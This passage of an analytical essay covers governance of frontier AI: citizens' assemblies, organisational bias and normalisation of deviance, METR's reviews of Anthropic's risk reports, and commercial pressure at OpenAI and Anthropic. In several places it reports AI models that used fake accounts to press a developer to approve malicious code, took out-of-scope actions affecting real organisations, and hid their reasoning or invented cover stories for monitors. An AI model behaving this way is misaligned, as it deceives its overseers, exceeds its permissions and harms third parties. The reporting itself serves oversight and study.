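An assembly might also help to slow the race. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which every hunter does best if all cooperate, but anyone who expects the others to give up does better by catching a hare alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs for two countries have the same structure. Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance about each other more than a world authority. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies invite them in and set the standards they apply. An assembly independent of both companies and governments might provide more credible assurance.

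Its independence would be hard to secure. In an assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population, about 17 would live in China and four in the United States. The US government might reject the result for that reason, and the Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. The first stage also relies on the companies whose power the constitution is meant to limit. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity and that AI models' own values could distort the summary. She cites an Economist comparison in which 25 models often held more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries.

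Other critics doubt the method itself. *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism* (Welp, 2026) argues that such assemblies do not restore public trust. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute favours studying the lasting publics through which citizens influence politics, rather than small groups that meet for a limited time. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises an OpenAI programme for inviting a representative sample of people to politely discuss questions that AI companies find a nuisance. A company can sponsor such a discussion without giving up any power.

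The assembly's greatest weakness is that it could not enforce its decisions. Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. She hopes countries that refused to take part would lose access to joint research and chips, but only governments and companies could impose those penalties. AI may also advance too quickly for the constitution to gain influence that slowly.

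A coalition of democracies would have chips, money and armies, but a weaker claim to speak for the rest of the world. The two proposals could be combined, since the coalition's first arrangement would be temporary and a global assembly could help negotiate the next one. By then, however, the coalition might control the most powerful AI in the world and be free to ignore the assembly's decisions.

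## Bias and institutional pride inside a project

A group with good aims can still be wrong about how dangerous its work is. Its members chose to join, have spent years on the project and share in its reputation, so they have reasons to think well of it. *Institutional pride* is an organisation's attachment to its own work, methods and reputation, which makes it discount outside criticism and overrate itself. Psychologists and accident investigators have described several ways sincere people misjudge their own projects, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

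### Motivated reasoning

*Motivated reasoning* is judging evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. People seldom ignore unwelcome evidence altogether, but they check it more closely than welcome evidence. Suppose a safety test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. A team accepts a good result straight away but repeats the test once after a bad one, which seems to them like ordinary care. A dangerous model then passes 36% of the time instead of 20%, because it gets a second chance whenever the first test catches it.

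In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with one person playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to agree on a settlement. Knowing their role before they read the file changed how people read the evidence, and 28% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterwards.

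Outside the laboratory, motives are harder to prove. An engineer who has seen a method work many times may reasonably doubt a single test in which it fails. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* that people with different prior beliefs can read the same evidence differently without wanting to reach a particular answer. Whether the cause is motive or prior belief, a project can protect itself by deciding what counts as a failed test before anyone sees the result.

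### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of *groupthink* in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). In a close-knit group that is cut off from outsiders and has a leader who makes his preference known, members keep their doubts to themselves and take each other's silence for agreement. Janis's best-known example is the Kennedy administration's decision to back the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

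Janis picked his cases knowing how they had ended, and later tests support only part of his groupthink theory. Flowers (1977), in *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, gave 40 small teams a problem to discuss. Teams whose leader encouraged all views proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leader pushed his own, but it made no difference whether the members knew each other. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had raters code historical accounts of political decisions, and traced the symptoms of groupthink to faulty procedures rather than to closeness among members or outside threats. Mullen and colleagues (1994) reviewed experiments and found that groups tended to decide worse when their members liked each other, and better when their members were committed to the task.

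A tight-knit AI project won't necessarily make bad decisions. Bigger worries than closeness are a domineering leader and isolation from outsiders. Bostrom's idea of physically isolating a joint project's scientists would make the project vulnerable to the second.

### Escalating commitment

People sometimes put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the other half read that a predecessor had chosen. Each student then saw figures showing that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave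 the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million on average.

Students gave the struggling division more money when the mistake was their own, and the division's greater need can't explain that difference. But the effect is not reliable. Staw and Fox (1977) found that it faded when students had to make several decisions in a row. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little sign of it in seven comparisons with 365 people making decisions about advertising and product design.

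Evidence from real organisations is rarer. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After senior managers left, banks were quicker to admit that loans had gone bad. New managers may simply want to blame old losses on their predecessors, but admitting the losses is still useful if they are real. An AI project could similarly ask people who did not choose its main training method to judge whether to continue with it.

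### Rejection of outside ideas

Engineers call the tendency to dismiss other people's ideas the *not-invented-here syndrome*. The classic study, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1982), covered 50 project groups in the research division of a large American company. On sample days over 15 weeks, staff recorded whom they had talked to about technical matters, and managers rated each group's performance. The longer a group's members had worked together, the better it performed, up to about a year and a half. Performance then levelled off, and was clearly lower in groups that had been together for five years or more. These long-standing groups also talked less to outsiders.

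But Katz and Allen measured conversations and ratings, and never observed a group turning down a good idea. They also compared different groups at one time instead of following the same groups as they aged. Perhaps the best people had left the old groups for newer projects, or managers had given the old groups duller work.

A later study, *Not Invented Here? Innovation in Company Towns* (Agrawal, Cockburn and Rosell, 2010), is more relevant to the choice between one project and several. It examined patents from 72 innovative places in North America, 12 of which had a single dominant firm. Inventors at the dominant firms built unusually often on their own firm's earlier inventions, and on the same ones year after year, while those at small firms in the same towns did not. A single AI project would dominate its field far more than any of these firms dominated a town, and secrecy would make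 it harder for outside ideas to reach it.

### Growing used to warning signs

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found an eroded O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the shuttle had come back safely. Each time erosion recurred, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, found technical reasons to accept that much damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

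The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against it because the weather was too cold. NASA managers objected, and a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The company then approved the launch. During the discussion, participants had looked for a link between temperature and seal damage only among flights that had damage. The presidential commission (1986) that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights too, and found damaged seals on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four colder flights.

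The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The 24 earlier flights were weak evidence for either estimate, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, 24 flights in a row will succeed 79% of the time. Likewise, an AI developer that has released a couple of dozen models without a catastrophe has only weak evidence that the risk per release is very low.

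NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures, although the design specification allowed no debris to hit the shuttle. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing, and managers did not pursue them. The board wrote that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, although the usual requirement is to prove that it is safe.

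The Challenger commission stressed a flawed decision process that kept important facts from senior managers. Vaughan thought the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, which would mean that replacing them would not have helped. Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were, a problem that experiments can avoid. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had people, some of them NASA staff, rate a fictional manager of a space mission. Participants rated him about as highly when luck alone had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong.

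OpenAI's failure to act on the signs it saw before the attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this pattern. The people handling the problem in July had failed to understand the earlier signs, rather than grown used to them.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near one, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The scientists designing the bomb at Los Alamos did not slow down. They tested one on 16 July, and the United States dropped another on Hiroshima three weeks later.

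Joseph Rotblat, who had helped to start the British bomb project, explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) why he left the Manhattan Project. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's head, say at a private dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. When Rotblat learned at the end of the year that the Germans had given up their own bomb project, he saw no reason to stay. Security officers suspected he was a spy. He was allowed to go on condition that he hid his reasons from his colleagues, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland.

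Rotblat also described why others stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to postpone the debate until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, a physicist who had organised a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's effects on the world, later regretted that he had not even considered leaving when Germany surrendered.

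Senior officials also showed signs of escalating commitment. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned President Roosevelt that the Manhattan Project had cost nearly $2 billion and that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". That is an argument for finishing the bomb because of the money already spent.

Bias is only part of the explanation. The war with Japan was still going on, and the officials in charge had never seen the bomb only as an answer to Germany. In May 1943 the committee supervising the project discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking over the project, he had regarded Russia as the enemy. So the leaders may have been pursuing their original aims, while many of the scientists did not stop to ask whether they shared those aims.

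### How AI developers judge themselves

Most of the public evidence about AI developers' self-assessments concerns Anthropic, because it has invited outsiders to check its own, so this evidence can't show whether Anthropic is more or less biased than its competitors. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models of that summer to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with reviews by two of its own researchers and by METR, the evaluation group that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

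METR has since reviewed further assessments, and the pattern has been much the same each time:

| What Anthropic assessed | Where METR agreed | What METR criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The risk was very low | Several of the supporting arguments were weak |
| Automation of research by Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The risk was very low | The evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer |
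| Misalignment, August 2026 | The risk was probably low | Anthropic's methods might not have detected a higher risk |
| Automation of AI research, August 2026 | The risk from models of mid-July was low | Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up |

In the second of these reviews, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff had too few participants and too crude a set of answers to prove much. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

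The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. The reviewers put less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring about later, more capable models. The review was also fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report.

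METR spent much longer on how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The company's public report in August said that AI was speeding up the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR saw. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

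METR's own best guess for October was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the difference between "just below two" and "about two" is small compared with the uncertainty. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

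The public wording was therefore defensible but one-sided. Other mistakes went in the same direction. When Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, it missed one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had also sent Congress a letter saying the incidents were best understood as the result of a set-up mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked it back. Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

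A handful of errors that all favour the company is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because reviewers search for unjustified reassurance and would have less reason to publicise a mistake that made Anthropic look worse. Anthropic has also reported much against its own interest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists further admissions, including that some unrestricted agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

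Outsiders can also agree with an AI developer about what a model did but disagree about why. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, as Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models could tell they were being tested. An AI developer would prefer the first explanation, so a second opinion is valuable.

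### Doubts among staff

People inside a project often see problems before its leaders admit them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that profits would take priority over safety.

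Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, whom she does not name. Her interviews show that the doubts are real, but not how common they are among the companies' thousands of employees. People with strong worries are also more likely to talk to a journalist. The leaders do not all dismiss these worries. Altman, for example, has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

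Some of the doubters want to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, supports this. Outside researchers and customers would also lose the chance to find faults in the strongest systems, so the developers would have to rely even more on their own judgment.

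Dissent has the most effect when the dissenters control something their leaders need. Engineers who are hard to replace can refuse to work on a training run, and the run will stop if enough of them do. Arguments alone are easier to overrule. Thiokol's engineers convinced their own managers at first, but had no power to stop them from changing their minds. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. Rotblat's departure made even less difference, because his colleagues did not learn the reason for it.

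### Whether a single project would judge itself better

A single project would have less need to defend a brand. It would not lose customers to a competitor if it admitted that a model was dangerous, and it could redo a test without worrying that a rival would release first. Its staff might also find it easier to praise other methods if their inventors had become colleagues.

Institutional pride can also bias a project that has no customers. The shuttle was NASA's only way to send people into space, and managers still came to trust it more than the evidence warranted. They had a schedule to keep and a budget to justify to Congress. A national AI project would face similar pressures and would also have a country's prestige to protect. An international one might hesitate to admit a failure that could make members leave.

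A single project would also lose a way of checking its figures. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times the earlier rate using the company's own benchmark index, but at only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. METR could not tell which, but without competitors' models it would not have known about the discrepancy. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. If the four had been one project, METR would have had no other developer to compare it with.

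Dissenters would also have less leverage in a single project. An engineer who leaves OpenAI in protest can work for Anthropic, and the threat of leaving gives OpenAI a reason to listen. Someone who left the only frontier project would have to stop working on frontier AI, and might be bound to secrecy as Rotblat was.

Competition gives people more reason to hide problems, but it also creates more outsiders who can find them. No study compares how well single projects and competing ones assess their own safety, so which effect is stronger is a matter of judgment. Merging would probably improve self-criticism only if the merged project replaced those outsiders with equally expert critics who did not depend on the project.

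### Remedies

Embedded evaluators have found things that Anthropic had missed or played down, but the company still controlled much of what they could tell others. METR's staff, the equivalent of about two and a half people full time, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They could publish their main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without the evidence nobody outside can check whether METR was right. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

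*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a bank could not audit it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. One member of the METR team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and METR had a colleague check that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

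These weaknesses are serious, but they don't justify answering "no". METR published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic shortly before the company went public, and Anthropic found the missed incident because it had to prepare records for outsiders. A law that guaranteed the evaluators' access, and a regulator that could read the unredacted report, would address much of what Gyges objects to. A single project would need both even more, since evaluators who fell out with it would have no other frontier developer to study.

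**Independent internal teams** can read everything and know where to look, but they share an employer, and often assumptions, with the people they review. The Columbia board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, and recommended a separate technical authority with sole power to grant exceptions to safety requirements. An AI project could copy this by giving its safety reviewers their own budget and the power to block a training run. Asking an AI for a second opinion is a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment, but Finke and Casper found that Anthropic's models tend to play down the company's controversies.

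**Protected dissent** means that people can object without losing their jobs. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Experiments suggest that real disagreement helps a group even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked three-person groups to choose between job candidates, with the facts spread among the members. Groups that disagreed at first found the best candidate more often, even if nobody had initially favoured that candidate. Appointing someone to play devil's advocate works less well. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people facing a sincere dissenter thought more openly, while those facing a role-player tended to think up more support for their own view. A project therefore needs members who actually disagree, and it will not have them if it hires only people who share its outlook.

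Rival teams within a merged project could restore some of the comparison between developers that a merger removes. One team might build a model and another try to prove it unsafe, with separate managers and equal access to computing power. But a rival team can have biases of its own. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. Most of them already believed that the agency was too complacent. When they found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, they suggested that it might exist undetected, and they exaggerated several other Soviet programmes. Rival teams are most useful if both must state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and if a serious disagreement halts training until someone outside both teams has settled it.

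## Commercial pressure on a project's mission

A developer may be unable to afford to stop, even when it knows it should. *Commercial pressure* is the influence of investors, revenue targets, staff shareholdings and computing costs on an organisation's decisions. One objection to a single project is that it would need so much money that its funders would end up changing its aims. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence on this, because both started with a public mission and then raised enormous sums.

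### Why stopping becomes expensive

The pressure builds up in four steps:

1. Frontier AI takes more computing power than donors will pay for.
2. The developer raises money from investors, who expect a return, and pays its staff partly in shares.
3. It signs long contracts for computing power, which it can honour only if its revenue keeps growing.
4. A pause then costs investors and staff money, and a long enough pause would leave the developer unable to pay its suppliers.

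Commercial pressure can affect a project's mission even if nobody involved is greedy. A chief executive who cares only about safety still has to pay for chips, and may reason that a bankrupt company can't make AI safer.

Anthropic's finances show the scale of the commercial pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which draws on the prospectus for the company's share offering, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion. The commitments make sense only if sales grow very quickly, which requires better models. But Anthropic also had $131 billion in hand, about a sixth of what it had committed, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. It could withstand losing a few months of sales, but not years without growth.

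Staff who own shares have a personal reason to dislike a pause, since a fall in the company's value reduces their wealth. This can change once the company is listed on a stock exchange, because employees who have sold their shares can afford to resign.

### OpenAI's three structures

| Period | Legal form | What investors could earn | What the non-profit controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Non-profit | Nothing, since it had only donors | Everything |
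| 2019–2025 | Non-profit in charge of a capped-profit company | A fixed multiple of their investment | The company's management, all profit above the caps, and any AGI |
| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation, overseen by the non-profit | No limit | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |

OpenAI's founders had expected to spend very little of their donors' $1 billion in the first few years. By 2019 its leaders had decided they would need billions for computing and staff, so they set up a company that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

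#### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board took Altman back, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and the investors had no vote. But the staff could leave, and Microsoft had the chips and the money to employ them. Many employees also had a lot to lose, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

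Money was probably not the staff's only motive. The directors had told the public little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, so staff who trusted him had no reason to side with the directors. The threat to leave also worked only because the staff had another company to go to.

#### The restructuring of 2025

A year later OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have objected. They obtained 20 concessions, and OpenAI became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other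 investors about 47%.

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these conditions, which Delaware's largely match:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
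- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more of the foundation's directors must serve only the foundation.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

These rules are stricter on safety decisions than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, calls the restructuring a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. The foundation lost its claim to profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI. Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves to overrule the company.

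Shareholders can also dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the other votes would have to be in favour. That protection weakens if the foundation's percentage falls because OpenAI issues new shares to raise money.

The foundation also has a financial interest in speed. It will receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* warns that this could bias the committee when it decides whether to release a model.

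#### Compliance after a year

Not For Private Gain (2026) went through the 20 conditions again in September 2026. The coalition judged that OpenAI had met five of them and presumably met eight more. Two were not yet due, one was impossible to judge from outside, and OpenAI had only partly met its duty to reduce risks to teenagers and others. The coalition suspected that OpenAI was breaking three:

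- **Putting the mission first in safety decisions.** On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The attack on Hugging Face followed.
- **Resources for the foundation.** The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that anyone works for it full time.
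- **Independent directors.** Several directors have business ties to OpenAI, including two new ones who run companies that are major customers.

The evidence on the first point is weak. Staff may have continued the tests because they misjudged the danger, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about the warning signs. There is also evidence that the committee has some power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted.

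In its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, OpenAI promises to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities in certain dangerous fields. In May 2026, it published a second, narrower framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks this second framework, which does not include the promise to stop.

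### Anthropic

Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so they never had to convert it from a charity. They also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that Mowshowitz read, the trust elects a majority of the directors. The founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary investors therefore have little direct control. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees, many of whom have much of their wealth in the company, can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

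When deciding about safety, OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests, while Anthropic's must balance those interests against the mission. Anthropic also has no agreement with an attorney general like the ones OpenAI has. OpenAI's safety decisions therefore have more formal protection from investors, although Anthropic has the better reputation for safety.

#### The dropped commitment to pause

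Anthropic promised in its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause developing more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic still held in October that efforts to pace AI development had to cover the whole industry. A month later, however, it delayed a training run on its own.

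An open-ended promise to pause is awkward for a company that wants investors, because nobody can tell them how much it will cost. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering less than four months after it dropped its promise. The timing doesn't prove that the offering was the reason, since a company worried only about its rivals would have had just as much reason to drop the promise.

#### The share offering

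Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Nine days later, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026).

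Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's duty to the public. Even if some did, the offering set a record. Investors may have accepted the duty because they didn't expect it to cost them much. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

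When a listed company announces a delay for the sake of caution, its share price can fall immediately. At Anthropic's first-day value, a 2% fall would cost shareholders $35 billion. Anthropic nevertheless announced its training delay eleven days after the listing, so its leaders were willing to risk at least some of that loss. The founders' special share makes this easier, because unhappy investors can sell their shares but can't vote the founders out.

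### The statement against Anthropic

The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also say the company uses its safety image to attract investors, staff and public support.

The signatories agree on little else. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists AI safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI as fast as possible. Among them are the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Center for AI Safety made three specific charges, which hold up to different degrees:

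- **Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage.** Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports this. He describes "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, as the core of the business plan. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.
- **It weakened its safety policy in February.** It did drop the unilateral commitments to pause.
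- **It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.** The record is mixed. Anthropic helped to bring about California's SB 53, which critics of the industry wanted. But Mowshowitz was not sure that a federal bill it had drafted, which leaked in October, would have been better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

None of this shows that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. The signatories acknowledge that its rivals are racing too, and they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

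An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that AI developers can be careful and still succeed commercially, and that "we remain true to our vision". This general defence does not address the three charges. Amodei had given a fuller defence in October, in reply to a different critic. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that had made AI safer but hurt Anthropic commercially. The largest was probably holding back its Mythos models, which Anthropic had in February but did not release generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that this had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that rivals win business by pointing to Anthropic's strict safeguards against biological weapons.

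Amodei repeated in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he has not said how much revenue. Mowshowitz's figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. As a rough guess, if Mythos would have added 10% to sales at that rate for four months, Anthropic gave up about $1.5 billion. That is a lot of money, but less than 2% of what the share offering raised.

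Nate Soares, who signed the statement, asks in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) whether it matters morally that people earn billions from a dangerous technology that they build because they think they can do it more safely than others. He has no confident answer, but he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Amodei's campaign for laws to slow the whole industry counts in his favour, but telling investors that Anthropic must build self-improving AI counts against him.

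### Money or rivalry

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept promises that required limited sacrifices, and dropped or weakened promises that might have required them to give up far more than they could predict. OpenAI's committee asked for delays to particular models, and Anthropic held one model back for four months. But OpenAI abandoned the profit caps and the non-profit's right to govern AGI, which would have required it to give up more as it became more successful. Anthropic dropped a promise that could have stopped its development for an unknown length of time.

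Investors' demands would explain this pattern, but so would rivalry. Even a company with no investors would avoid an open-ended pause if a rival was close behind, and OpenAI needed so much capital partly because it wanted to stay at the frontier. There are only two companies to study, and both had investors and close rivals throughout, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. Comparing them with a well-funded developer that had no competitors would help, but no such developer exists.

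Arithmetic can at least show how the two costs differ. Suppose a new model would bring a steady yearly profit, and investors require a return of 8% a year. If the developer has no rivals, a one-year delay moves the whole stream of profit back by a year, so its present value falls by

1 − 1/1.08 ≈ 7%.

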